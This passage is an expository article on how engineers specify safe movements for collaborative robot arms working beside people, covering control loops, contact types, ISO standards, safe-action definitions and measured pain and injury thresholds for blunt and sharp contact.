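# Specifying safe actions for robots in close contact with humans

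## How robot arms work near people and how they can hurt them

A robot arm is a chain of rigid links connected by powered joints, with a gripper or other tool at the far end. Factories have traditionally kept people away from moving arms, usually with a fence. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have introduced lighter arms with rounded edges and better sensors, often called "collaborative robots" or "cobots", to work beside people without a fence. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that even careful planning leaves some chance of contact with these arms, because people move in unforeseen ways. Someone therefore has to specify which movements are acceptable. Engineers mostly do this by setting limits on outcomes, such as the force of a contact or the distance to a person, and checking movements against those limits.

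A simple workplace shows most of the difficulties. A worker sits at an assembly bench with their left hand resting on it. A seven-joint robot arm on the far side picks metal brackets from a tray and holds each one out for the worker to take with their right hand. Between the tray and the handover point, the gripper passes over the bench, close to the worker's left hand.

### From a command to a movement

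Each joint gives the arm one independent way to move, which roboticists call a degree of freedom, so this arm has seven. (The draft vocabulary in *Robotics* (2025), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reserves that term for the motion of a body in space, which has at most six, and recommends "axis" for a robot's joints, but common usage has not changed.) Placing the gripper takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. The seventh joint is spare, and it generally lets the arm swing its elbow while the gripper stays still. This helps the arm reach around obstacles, but a worker who watches only the gripper can miss the part of the arm that is about to touch them.

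The state of a seven-joint arm is the position and speed of every joint at one moment, fourteen numbers in all. The German manufacturer Franka Robotics (2026) also builds a sensor into each joint of its seven-joint research arm to measure torque, or turning force. According to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*, the arm reports its joint positions, speeds and torques a thousand times a second, together with an estimate of any force from outside. These readings don't include the position of a worker's hand, so the control software can detect the hand only through a separate sensor, such as a camera, or once contact produces a torque that the arm's own motion does not explain. A safety analysis that depends on where the person is has to add the person's position and speed to the state.

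Every millisecond, Franka Robotics' control software calls a function the programmer wrote. The function receives the robot's current readings and returns an action, the command for one control step. The action can be a set of joint torques, positions or speeds, or a target pose for the gripper, meaning its position and orientation. The rule that turns sensor readings into the next action is called the policy, whether a programmer wrote it or a computer learned it from data. A policy can be very crude. One of Franka's sample programs ignores the readings and swings the last four joints back and forth by about 12 degrees, based only on elapsed time. Franka tells users to make sure there is enough free space before they run it.

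Suppose the policy on the assembly bench asks for the gripper to descend at 250 millimetres per second. That is the ceiling for the "reduced speed" function in the current robot standard, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article from a consultancy on machinery rules. In one millisecond the gripper should drop by a quarter of a millimetre. The robot's controller works out which joint movements would produce that drop, and which torques would make the joints follow. A programmer can also skip this stage and send torques directly, in which case the controller adds two corrections:

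τ_c = τ_d + τ_f + τ_g

τ_d is the torque the programmer requests, τ_f compensates for friction in the motor, τ_g supports the arm's weight, and τ_c is the torque the joint receives. If the programmer sets τ_d to zero, the arm does not collapse, because the motors still hold it up. The joints turn and lower the gripper, the sensors measure the new state, and the next one-millisecond cycle begins. The poses the gripper passes through form a path, and a path with its timing is a trajectory.

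The loop has weak points even when the policy is sound. The programmer's function has roughly 0.3 milliseconds to finish its calculation. If a command fails to arrive, the controller keeps the last acceleration or torque, and it starts to brake only after 20 milliseconds without a command. At 250 millimetres per second, the gripper travels about 5 millimetres in that time. The arm also halts when the estimated outside force passes a threshold, but Franka warns that this feature meets no safety norm and gives the user no guarantee. The estimate is less accurate when the arm accelerates hard, so with a low threshold, an abrupt movement can trigger the halt although nothing has touched the arm.

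### What happens when arm and person meet

In the mildest case, a worker reaches across the bench for a screwdriver and the robot's elbow knocks their forearm. This is called unconstrained contact because the body part can recoil freely. How much it hurts depends on the speed and mass behind the blow, and the gripper's speed doesn't reliably indicate the elbow's. In certain postures, called singularities, an arm can keep its gripper moving steadily along a line only by turning some joints extremely fast. ISO warns that these speeds can surprise an operator.

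When a robot arm presses on a person, its motors keep supplying force after the first touch. Many controllers act like a spring between the gripper and its target position. If a shoulder blocks the arm, the gap widens and the push gets stronger. One of Franka Robotics' sample settings gives the gripper a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. With that setting, a person who holds the gripper 1 centimetre short of its target feels about 20 newtons, the weight of a two-kilogram bag, and at 5 centimetres about 100 newtons. Controllers designed only for accurate positioning are often far stiffer.

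The resting hand is in more danger than the shoulder because the table stops it from moving away if the gripper comes down on it. This is called constrained contact, or clamping. An arm can also clamp a finger between two of its own links as the elbow folds, and the force is greater closer to the joint. A joint that exerts 30 newton-metres pushes with 60 newtons half a metre away, but with 300 newtons 10 centimetres away. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) tells installers to look for places where the robot can trap a body part within itself, and for fixtures, walls and building supports that it could trap someone against.

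The literature uses the terms transient and quasi-static contact in two senses, which causes some confusion. ISO's 2016 definitions distinguish quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp the body part against something, from transient contact, in which the body part can recoil or pull back. Zanella and colleagues use the terms for two phases of a collision. The transient phase comes first and is brief (they say the standard counts it as lasting under half a second), and a slower quasi-static phase follows. The two senses roughly agree for a forearm knocked in mid-air, but they differ for the hand on the table, where the first instant of the gripper's landing is transient by duration but quasi-static by ISO's definition because the hand is trapped.

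It is clearer to separate the timing of a contact from whether the body part can get away. "Transient" then describes the first blow, and "quasi-static" describes the sustained pressing that can follow it. A contact of either kind is "constrained" if the body part is trapped and "unconstrained" if it can move away. When the gripper lands on the hand, the contact is constrained throughout, transient at first and then quasi-static. If an arm presses on the shoulder of a seated worker who could roll the chair back, the contact is quasi-static but unconstrained. Both distinctions affect the injury, because people tolerate more force in a short bump than in a long squeeze, and a body part that is free to move absorbs less of the blow.

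Force is also a poor measure of the harm a sharp edge can do. The bracket in the gripper may have a raw metal edge, and a push that would be harmless from a padded surface can cut when it is concentrated on a line a fraction of a millimetre wide. The current standard therefore limits pressure as well as force. IBF Solutions explains that the pressure limits matter most for sharp tools and workpieces, and the force limits for broad contact with the arm itself. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots said that even a robot too weak to hurt anyone needs proper guarding if it is handling a knife.

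### Hazard, harm and risk

In machinery safety, terms such as harm, hazard and risk have fixed meanings, though people often mix them up in everyday speech. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the general standard on which the robot standards build, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The descending gripper and the edge of the bracket are both hazards. When the worker's hand is underneath, the worker is in a hazardous situation, which means only that a person is exposed to a hazard. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

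A powerful welding arm behind a locked fence is therefore a serious hazard but usually a small risk. The light arm on the assembly bench is a lesser hazard, but it passes the worker's hand hundreds of times a shift, so even a small chance of contact on each pass adds up. A risk assessment involves identifying the hazards, estimating the risk from each and judging whether the designers have reduced it enough. ISO calls the risk that remains "residual risk" and assumes in its definitions that there will be some.

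Zanella and colleagues raise two questions without claiming to settle them. The first is whether a system can count as safe if it has a small but real chance of hurting someone. ISO's practical answer is yes, provided the risk is low enough to accept. The second is whether pain counts as harm if it leaves no injury. On a strict reading of the definition of harm it may not, but the force limits for robots working beside people are based on measurements of when pressure begins to hurt. In that respect, the robot rules are more cautious than the general definition requires.

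Designers also have to reduce risk in the order that ISO sets for robots that share a workspace with people. The first step is to remove the hazard. On the assembly bench, that could mean smoothing the edge of the bracket, or moving the tray so that the gripper no longer crosses the part of the table where the hand rests. The second step is to control the hazard before it reaches anyone, for example by limiting speed or force, or by stopping the robot. Training, warning signs and protective gloves are the last resort, because they work only as long as people remember them.

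### The standards and what they cover

ISO 10218-1, the first part of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it, which ISO regards as partly completed machinery. The second part, ISO 10218-2, covers the finished installation. Both replaced editions from 2011, and the second part grew from 72 pages to 223. The revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that was ISO's first detailed guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. The contact limits moved unchanged into an annex of the second part, as Zanella and colleagues note, so research that cites the 2016 document still uses current limits.

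The revision also sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak machines that pose no significant hazard by themselves. Class II has stricter requirements for the control system, and IBF Solutions expects the great majority of industrial robots to fall into it.

The 2025 standard recognises three ways for a person and a moving robot to share a space:

- In hand-guided control, the person leads the arm by hand.
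- In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows down or stops before the person can reach it.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but the force and pressure of the contact have to stay below set limits.

The 2016 document had a fourth, in which the robot stands still under power while someone is in its workspace. The new edition keeps this as a general safety function, "monitored standstill", which any installation can use. The arm on the assembly bench needs power and force limiting because it cannot keep its distance from a person while handing over a bracket.

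The term "collaborative robot" does not appear in the new standard. ISO reasons that people can verify collaboration only for a whole application, which includes the tool, the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment as well as the robot. On the assembly bench, an engineer could replace the metal bracket with a plastic cap, or lower the handover point by 10 centimetres so that the gripper skims the table. Either change would alter the danger to the hand, even with the same arm. ISO compares a robot that handles a small hot metal bolt with one that handles a large box of paper tissues. The change also responded to a practical worry, since Zanella and colleagues describe a belief that cobots are safe by design, which leads companies to install them with too few precautions. Under the new wording, a manufacturer can sell an arm with functions that make a collaborative application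 possible, but whoever installs it still has to show that the application is safe.

ISO 10218 applies only to industrial workplaces, where the people near the robot are working adults and not members of the public. It excludes medical and healthcare uses, prosthetics and other aids for disabled people, service robots that the public can approach, consumer products, and any machine that lifts or carries people. It covers arms on mobile platforms but not the hazards of the platform's own travel, which matters for humanoid robots. An arm that hands brackets to a factory worker therefore falls under the standard, but the same arm handing a cup to a patient in a care home does not, although the patient may be frailer and less able to pull a hand away. For robots outside industry, ISO's 2016 document says only that its safety principles "can be useful".

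## Why the safe movements cannot be listed in advance

The most direct way to make the assembly bench safe would be to list every safe movement and forbid the rest, and such lists exist for some machines. A list is hard to write for an arm beside a person because there are so many possible movements, their safety depends on the surroundings and on what can happen afterwards, and untested movements lie between the tested ones. These difficulties have partial solutions, each with drawbacks.

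### What makes an action safe

Whether a command is safe depends on the robot's situation when it carries out the command. Lowering the gripper by a quarter of a millimetre is harmless when the gripper is 30 centimetres above an empty table, but if the gripper is already pressing on a worker's hand, the same command makes it press harder.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat safety as a function of an action and a state together, and they note that engineers often enlarge the state to include whatever else matters for safety. For an arm near a person, this means the positions and speeds of the arm and the person, the surrounding objects, and the tool with anything it holds. Call this combination the situation, s. An action a is safe in s if every situation that could follow is acceptable and still leaves the robot at least one safe action.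 In symbols, adapted from Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*:

A_safe(s) = { a : Next(s, a) ⊆ S_safe }

Next(s, a) contains every situation that action a could lead to from situation s. It usually contains many situations, because the worker can move in many ways while the robot carries out the command. The safe set, S_safe, contains the situations that respect all the limits and from which the robot can keep respecting them. A_safe(s) is the set of actions that are safe in situation s.

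The definition looks circular because safe situations and safe actions depend on each other. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) handles this in the usual way, by taking the largest set of situations that meets both conditions at once. A complete list of safe movements would need an entry for every combination of situation and action.

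### Too many situations to check

If an engineer divides the range of each of the fourteen numbers in the arm's state into 100 levels, there are 100^14, or 10^28, cells to check. A computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 3 × 10^11 years, more than twenty times the age of the universe. Even this grid is coarse. A joint that turns through 330 degrees is divided into steps of 3.3 degrees, and each step can move the end of an 80-centimetre arm by almost 5 centimetres. Adding the position and velocity of one of the worker's hands brings the total to 10^40 cells, and the computer would still have to try every possible action in each one.

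ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a counterexample. It works from a table that scores each action in each situation. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), the table describes an encounter by seven variables and has 120 million grid points. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) explains that the system has only five possible outputs: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no manoeuvre.

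So a list is feasible with seven variables, though already awkward. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Engineers proposed 45 neural networks that together approximate it in about 3 megabytes, but at the time nobody had proved that the networks would prevent every collision. An arm has fourteen variables, not counting those for the person. With the same spacing, this would square the number of grid points, and the table would grow to roughly 240 million gigabytes.

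Methods that compute the safe set itself on a grid reach their limit even sooner, at about five or six variables according to Derajić. Derajić trained neural networks to approximate the set for systems with up to 13 variables, one fewer than the arm has, but an approximation can be wrong about individual states.

The counting argument is weaker for industrial robots, because many of them repeat one fixed programme. If the path and timing never change, the time since the start determines the arm's whole state. A ten-second cycle at a thousand commands a second contains 10,000 states, and a computer can check every one for collisions with the bench and the fixtures. If a fence keeps people out, the path may need no other check.

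Without the fence, the programme still determines the arm's movements but not the person's. In *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification*, Althoff, Giusti and colleagues describe the possible future motions of the people nearby as uncountable. In *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, Beckert, Pereira and Althoff used pre-programmed paths, but their software still checked each short piece against the person's possible movements just before the arm carried it out. A fixed path also prevents the arm from adjusting a handover to the position of the worker's hand.

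### The same reach in different surroundings

A robot's reach across a workbench is harmless in free air, but the same joint movements can crush a worker's hand if it lies between the gripper and the table. If the gripper holds a blade, even a light touch can cut. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caregiving robot holding a knife. The danger depends on where the blade points, so knowing that a person is close or that the tool is sharp is not enough. Turning the wrist can make a safe position dangerous even if the gripper stays in the same place.

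Which movements are safe also depends on the person. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, give the example of contact near the head or airway of a premature infant, where limits measured on other people cannot be used. The task even affects what "safe" means. In assembly work, the survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) links safety closely to avoiding jams and excessive contact forces, whereas a robot that touches a person also has to allow for unpredictable behaviour and for whether the person feels safe.

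An engineer could list safe movements for a factory that keeps the context constant, with one tool, one type of bracket and trained adults, but the list would be reliable only until someone changed the set-up. The engineer could instead assume the worst, treating every workpiece as a blade and every hand as trapped. That would require no information about the context, but it would rule out the handover, which requires a hand at the gripper.

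### Safe now, with no way out

A gripper 8 centimetres above the worker's hand has touched nobody. Suppose it is descending at 1 metre per second and the arm can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 centimetres to stop, so it will hit the hand if the hand stays there and the gripper has no time to swerve. Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, gave such states their name. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, defines them as follows:

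s is an inevitable collision state if, for every φ, there is a time t at which φ(s, t) is a collision.

Here φ is a complete sequence of future commands, and φ(s, t) is the state at time t when the robot starts from s and follows φ. If at least one sequence avoids collision forever, s is not a state from which collision is inevitable.

For straight-line braking, the distance needed is

d = v² / 2a

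where v is the speed and a the strongest possible braking. At 250 millimetres per second, the gripper in the example would stop within about 6 millimetres. If an object approaches at a steady speed v_b, the robot has to stop and then back away just as fast, and Fraichard shows that the distance becomes (v + v_b)² / 2a. With the hand rising at 1 metre per second, the 10 centimetres turn into 40. A list of collision-free positions would include the gripper at 8 centimetres, although at that speed no command could save the hand.

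Fraichard concludes that a robot's planner must in general account for the robot's own dynamics and the future movements of others, with no limit on how far ahead it looks. Robots that break these rules can still operate without accidents. The software of three museum guides, Minerva, Rhino and Robox, checked that the robot could stop before hitting an object, but it treated walking visitors as stationary. The robots worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. Fraichard conjectured that this was only because the visitors got out of the way, and that the robots might have hit people who could not see them. No data support this conjecture, but it shows why months without an accident don't prove that each action was safe.

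Fraichard grants exceptions to the demand that a robot look ahead without limit. A slow robot can ignore its own dynamics, and among stationary objects it only needs to look ahead for as long as it takes to stop. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, likewise notes that at low speeds the states that inevitably lead to collision are almost the same as the states already in collision. A list of collision-free positions would then be nearly right, but only for a slow robot in surroundings that don't move.

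For faster motion, LaValle knows of no practical way to determine accurately whether a state makes a collision unavoidable, and Althoff and colleagues found that the available methods did not extend to arms with many joints. Engineers can avoid mapping all these states by keeping one checked escape ready, usually a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a stop. Having this escape shows that a collision can still be avoided from the present state, as long as a person touching the stopped arm doesn't count as a collision.

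### The motions between two tests

A gripper can be clear of a worker's hand when it is 10 centimetres to the left and when it is 10 centimetres to the right, but the straight path between those positions goes through the hand. Testing more positions narrows the gaps but cannot close them, because there are infinitely many positions between any two. Learned safety checks have the same weakness. Derajić warns that a low error at the tested states does not guarantee a low error at the states between them.

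Mathematics can close the gaps if there is a bound on how fast the outcome changes. The distance from a point to the nearest obstacle cannot change by more than the point moves. If a point on the gripper is 20 centimetres from the nearest surface, that one measurement also clears every position less than 20 centimetres away. In general, suppose an outcome f changes by at most L for each unit of movement:

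|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

If the safety margin changes by at most L per unit change in position, a margin of m at position x means that every position within m / L of x is also safe. For example, if no part of an arm is more than 80 centimetres from a joint's axis, turning that joint moves each part by at most 80 centimetres times the angle in radians. With 20 centimetres of clearance all round, the joint can therefore turn by up to 14 degrees without the arm touching anything.

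A finite number of tests can therefore cover a continuous range of motion, but the covered region shrinks with the clearance. At 1 centimetre, about the distance at which a handover takes place, the joint can turn by only 0.7 degrees. The result also stops being valid when the person moves. At 1.6 metres per second, the upper-body speed that Beckert and colleagues take from an ISO standard, a hand crosses the 20 centimetres in an eighth of a second.

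Distance also changes more smoothly than most outcomes. Tilting a bracket by a few degrees can bring an edge into contact with the skin instead of a flat face, which multiplies the pressure. L is then so large that each test covers almost no other movements.

### Standing still and moving slowly

A short list of safe movements, standing still or moving very slowly, seems to avoid all these difficulties. The reduced-speed limit of 250 millimetres per second follows this principle. Beckert and colleagues quote the reasoning in an earlier ISO standard that people would have time to get away or stop the robot. That standard limited only the speed of the tool, but Beckert and colleagues apply their own limit to every point on the arm, since a person may touch the robot's elbow first.

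A list of always-safe movements would not require mapping the fourteen-dimensional space or knowing much about the person's intentions. Slow movement does not really belong on it, because a slow arm can still crush a trapped hand or cut someone with a blade. Standing still is the only remaining option, and it is also unsafe if the arm is already pressing on someone.

Listing safe movements in advance can also keep the robot from working. Beckert and colleagues point out that if the software has to allow for everything a nearby person might do, the robot may be unable to move at all. Pagliarani and colleagues describe the same failure in robots designed purely to avoid contact, which may halt or withdraw so often that nobody can work with them. In a user study by Althoff and colleagues, a robot that checked each planned movement while running stood idle 36 per cent less than one that followed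 the safety standards of the time. Both approaches kept people safe, so the extra waiting came from the coarser rule in the standards.

### Awkward cases for the definition

If a worker runs into an arm that has been standing still, and every contact counts as unacceptable, then the arm had no safe action, because an arm bolted to a bench cannot retreat from a person who keeps coming. Zanella and colleagues mention this as a case where defining safety becomes a philosophical problem. In practice, engineers change what counts as acceptable. Under "passive safety", as Krasowski and colleagues describe it, an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count against the robot. This makes proofs possible, but taken alone it would also allow an arm to be parked with the raw edge of a bracket facing the aisle. The definition therefore has to include the tool and its direction even when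 the robot is at rest.

A handover of hot tea raises a different problem. Pagliarani and colleagues express a force limit as a margin,

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

where F is the contact force and F_max the most that is allowed for that person in that context. With an illustrative limit of 100 newtons, a push of 10 newtons leaves a comfortable margin of 0.9, even if the push tips the tea over the person's wrist. Pagliarani and colleagues say that heat needs criteria of its own. Opening the gripper takes almost no force, yet it is safe only once the person has hold of the cup. Hard braking, a sensible reaction when the arm carries a bracket, can now cause the scald. The definition can handle all of this, but only if whoever describes the safe set has thought of hot liquid and has limited how far the cup may tilt and how abruptly it may move.

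Zanella and colleagues call switching the robot off the trivial way to satisfy the standards. This is consistent with the definition of a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues count "taking no action" as an action, so the definition applies to it and will often permit it. The definition only determines which actions are permissible, so a specification also needs the task to determine which of them is worth doing. Switching off also has consequences, so if the arm is holding up a heavy part, someone has to check what happens to the part when the power goes off.

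### Limiting outcomes instead

Engineers therefore specify which outcomes are acceptable, and the control software checks each proposed action against them. Wu and colleagues write every rule as a record with five entries: a part of the robot, a person or object, a quantity to measure, the kind of limit, and a threshold. "Gripper, person, distance, at least, 30 centimetres" is one rule. It covers every posture of the arm and also applies to a different arm. Engineers must first translate a rule stated in words, such as "do not point the blade at anyone", into a measurable angle.

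Walter and colleagues distinguish a safe action set that someone specifies directly from one that a computer derives from limits on states. A cap on joint speed is specified directly, and checking it takes a single comparison. Deriving the set can be intractable even when the limits on states are simple, because the computer has to work out everything that might follow from each action. Some rules combine the two approaches. For example, engineers derive a speed limit for each body part from a force limit beforehand, and the controller then enforces the speed limit directly.

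To keep the calculation manageable, the software usually overestimates the range of possible outcomes and approves an action only if that whole range stays within the limits. The approved actions are therefore a subset of the safe ones, as Krasowski and colleagues stress, so the check may reject a harmless movement. It never approves a dangerous one as long as the underlying model covers everything the robot and the person can do. When an action fails the check, the robot needs another that has already passed, such as a stop prepared one step earlier.

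A person still has to list the outcomes to limit, such as force, pressure, cuts and burns. This list is far shorter than a list of 10^28 cells, and much of it can be reused for other robots. However, there is no proof that the list is complete. Software that limited only force and distance would have approved the movement that spilled the tea.

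## How much contact hurts or injures a person

A force limit depends on what counts as harm. If the gripper presses on the worker's hand with slowly rising force, the worker first feels pressure, then pain, then more pain than they are willing to bear. At some point the tissue bruises or breaks. Researchers have measured different points on this scale with volunteers, dead bodies, animal tissue and crash-test dummies. The limits in the robot standard come from the lower end of the scale, and mostly from slow, blunt pressing on healthy adults.

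### Pain as a stand-in for injury

Pain onset is the force or pressure at which a person first reports pain. The greatest bearable pain comes later, and a bruise, which is bleeding under unbroken skin, usually later still. Cuts, damaged tendons and fractures are injuries of a different order. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, sort the outcomes into five classes, which they adapted from the general machinery standard:

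- S0: no visible injury, including pain and dents in the skin that fade
- S1: a minor injury that heals and needs only first aid, such as a cut
- S2: an injury that heals but needs a doctor, such as a fracture
- S3: a permanent injury, such as the loss of a finger
- S4: death

The robot standard's target is S0. Its force and pressure limits differ by body region and come largely from measurements of pain onset. According to Zanella and colleagues, the limits are based on pain because it begins before even mild injury does, so a pressure that does not hurt should not injure either.

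Another reason, a practical one, is that hardly any accurate data exist on mild injury in living people, because most injury research uses dead bodies, dummies and reconstructed accidents. One advantage of such research is that it can objectively measure the load that breaks a bone, whereas pain thresholds depend on what people report and vary more from person to person.

The weak point of the reasoning is that pain and injury are different processes, with no direct relation according to *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, by Park, Haddadin and colleagues. Zanella and colleagues compare a needle with a foam ball that delivers the same energy. The needle exerts a pressure of more than 1,000 newtons per square centimetre and causes sharp pain, while the ball stays below 50 newtons per square centimetre and may cause none. A pain limit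 therefore applies only to contacts that resemble those in the experiment that set it.

### Where the standard's numbers come from

The main source is a University of Mainz project reported in 2014. According to Zanella and colleagues, the researchers followed a fixed procedure, pressing on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recording when the pressure began to hurt. They pressed slowly, so the results describe sustained squeezing, not a blow.

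The second, older source is a set of recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots, which the German accident insurers published in 2009 and revised in 2011. The recommendations contained reference measurements and acceptable forces, but had a different aim, which was to keep the risk of minor injury low. The standard's limits thus combine two ideas of harm, although people often call them pain limits.

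Neither source covers collisions. The standard doubles the slow-pressing limits for the first half-second of a contact, on the grounds that tissue withstands a brief load better than a long one. Zanella and colleagues trace this to studies from 1995 and 2003. The exceptions are the skull, forehead and face, where the limit for a brief blow is the same as for slow pressing. On the assembly bench, a gripper that lands on the worker's hand with one and a half times the slow-pressing limit would be acceptable at first but would have to ease off within half a second.

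The standard also converts its limits into energy, measured in joules, by treating the body part as a spring. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these values from the final draft of the current edition. The last column compares each value to a more familiar event.

| Body part | Energy limit for blunt contact | Equivalent drop of a 100-gram weight |
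|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 11 cm |
| Hand | 0.49 J | 50 cm |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 1.3 m |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 1.5 m |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 1.6 m |

The chest can take about fifteen times as much energy as the face. A robot that cannot detect which part of the body it might hit must keep every contact within the limit for the face.

### What volunteers report

Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, checked the standard's limits by measuring when volunteers first felt pain and how much they could bear. Pain began below the limits, and the greatest bearable pain came above them. Very few of the volunteers who went as far as they could bear had a minor bruise afterwards.

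Han and colleagues used the third quartile of their measurements, the value that three quarters of them do not exceed, and they report that ISO's 2016 document also treats this value as representative. At a limit set this way, roughly three quarters of the volunteers would already have felt pain. The limits therefore do not guarantee painless contact, although few healthy adults would bruise at that level.

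Researchers interpret the evidence differently. Thumm and colleagues think the volunteer studies seem to confirm the limits for blunt clamping, though they add that the results vary widely. The disagreement may come partly from what each study measured. People judge subjectively when pressure becomes pain, and their judgement also depends on the object's shape and how quickly the force is applied.

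Newer experiments replace slow pressing with impacts, which tests the doubling rule more directly. Han and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, measured the force at which collisions begin to hurt. Behrens and colleagues ran several studies of blunt contact with volunteers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Germany. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, list two of these studies, from 2014 and 2022, under pain onset and a third, from 2023, under bruising of the hand and arm.

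The 2023 study is a partial exception to the rule that researchers cannot injure volunteers. Researchers can cause a small bruise with consent, but nobody would approve a test that cut or broke people's fingers. Volunteers are the only subjects who can report pain, but tests on them can show almost nothing about the upper half of the scale.

### Blows to the head

Robot researchers first borrowed their injury measures from car safety. The best known is the Head Injury Criterion, which engineers use in crash tests to judge the danger of severe head injury. Park and colleagues noted that no service robot of the time exceeded its critical values, because robots move much more slowly than crashing cars. But a robot could stay well below those values and still split someone's scalp. Haddadin and others therefore proposed measures closer to the injuries a robot might cause, such as the force that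 breaks a facial bone and the compression of the chest.

Park and colleagues studied milder injuries, namely bruises and torn skin. They modelled the head as a 4.5-kilogram mass with 3 millimetres of scalp over the skull, and the robot as a rounded mass with or without padding. They checked the model against earlier research on impacts to cadaver heads at 2.2 to 4.3 metres per second. The predicted and measured forces agreed well until the skull broke, at several thousand newtons.

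Force alone is a poor guide, as two of these impacts show. In both, a 4.5-kilogram impactor struck the forehead at 3.5 metres per second, and the force was a little over 4,000 newtons. In the model, the peak stress in the tissue was about 14 megapascals for the blunter impactor, which had a radius of 30 millimetres, and about 27 megapascals for the sharper one, which had a radius of 8 millimetres.

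The model also helps with design. Stress rises with the robot's mass but then levels off, so for a typical industrial robot, whose effective mass in a collision is more than about 10 kilograms, speed matters more than additional mass. Padding reduces stress if it is soft and thick enough, but a thin layer compresses completely and then barely helps.

Tests on dead bodies can show when a skull breaks, but not when a living person would feel pain or bruise. The equations are also not valid for sharp objects, because they assume a rounded surface that is larger than the area it touches.

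### Edges and points on a trapped hand

The metal bracket on the assembly bench is an example of this second gap. A force of 100 newtons spread over 1 square centimetre gives a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through an edge 2 centimetres long and a tenth of a millimetre wide gives 5,000. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues point out that the standard's thresholds come from contact areas of at least 1 square centimetre, and that the standards advise designers to avoid contact with edges and corners. A robot that handles screwdrivers or circuit boards cannot always avoid such contact.

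To find out what such tools do to a trapped hand, the researchers dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto animal tissue at 0.2 to 2 metres per second. The weights ended in one of three metal shapes: a straight ridge with a right angle, a pointed corner (which the papers call an "edge"), and a sheet 1.5 millimetres thick. The researchers made 351 impacts on pigs' dew claws, the small side toes, which resemble human fingers, and another 117 on chicken drumsticks for comparison. The table gives the mean force and standard deviation, in newtons, for impacts that only dented the skin and for those that cut it.

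| Shape | Pig, dent only | Pig, cut | Chicken, dent only | Chicken, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 498 ± 389 | 1,279 ± 772 | 77 ± 20 | 93 ± 27 |
| Corner | 197 ± 192 | 496 ± 391 | 32 ± 8 | 78 ± 18 |
| Sheet | 350 ± 351 | 860 ± 448 | 19 ± 3 | 94 ± 0 |

Pig skin needed 6 to 14 times as much force as chicken skin before it was cut. Human skin is hard to place in this range. On the back of the hand it is about 2.3 millimetres thick, which is within the range for pigs (1 to 6 millimetres) and thicker than chicken skin (0.6 to 1.5 millimetres), but slaughterhouses heat pig skin, which toughens it. Results also varied greatly within each group, and the team repeated each condition only three times and drew no statistical conclusions.

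Pig bone seems to be a better substitute for human bone. The sheet broke the pig claws at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. In an earlier German study, fingers from dead bodies were clamped in a car window, and most broke between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons.

Thumm and colleagues conclude from this work that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage when a sharp object traps a hand. Kirschner and colleagues do not state this conclusion, but the energies support it. Thumm and colleagues used Kirschner and colleagues' data to derive clamping limits of 0.02 joules for the corner, 0.05 for the ridge and 0.11 for the sheet. The standard's blunt limit for the hand is 0.49 joules, which is 4 to 25 times higher.

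The standard's energy limit applies only to blunt contact. Its separate pressure limits should reveal a dangerous edge, but only if the installer measures the pressure with the real workpiece in the gripper. An installer who checks force alone, or relies on a low speed, could miss the danger. Suppose the arm on the assembly bench lowers a bracket at the "reduced speed" of 250 millimetres per second. With a light arm like this, the mass a person would feel at the gripper is typically 3 to 6 kilograms, so the impact energy is 0.09 to 0.19 joules. This is well within the blunt limit for a hand, but enough for a corner or a ridge to cut trapped pig skin.

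Robots may still be able to use sharp tools safely, however. Kirschner and colleagues chose arm postures that put less than 2 kilograms behind the tool, then drove a screwdriver at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board at 0.2 metres per second into pig claws held against a wall. Many of the 29 successful hits left dents, but none caused cuts or damaged muscle or bone.

### Edges and points on a free hand

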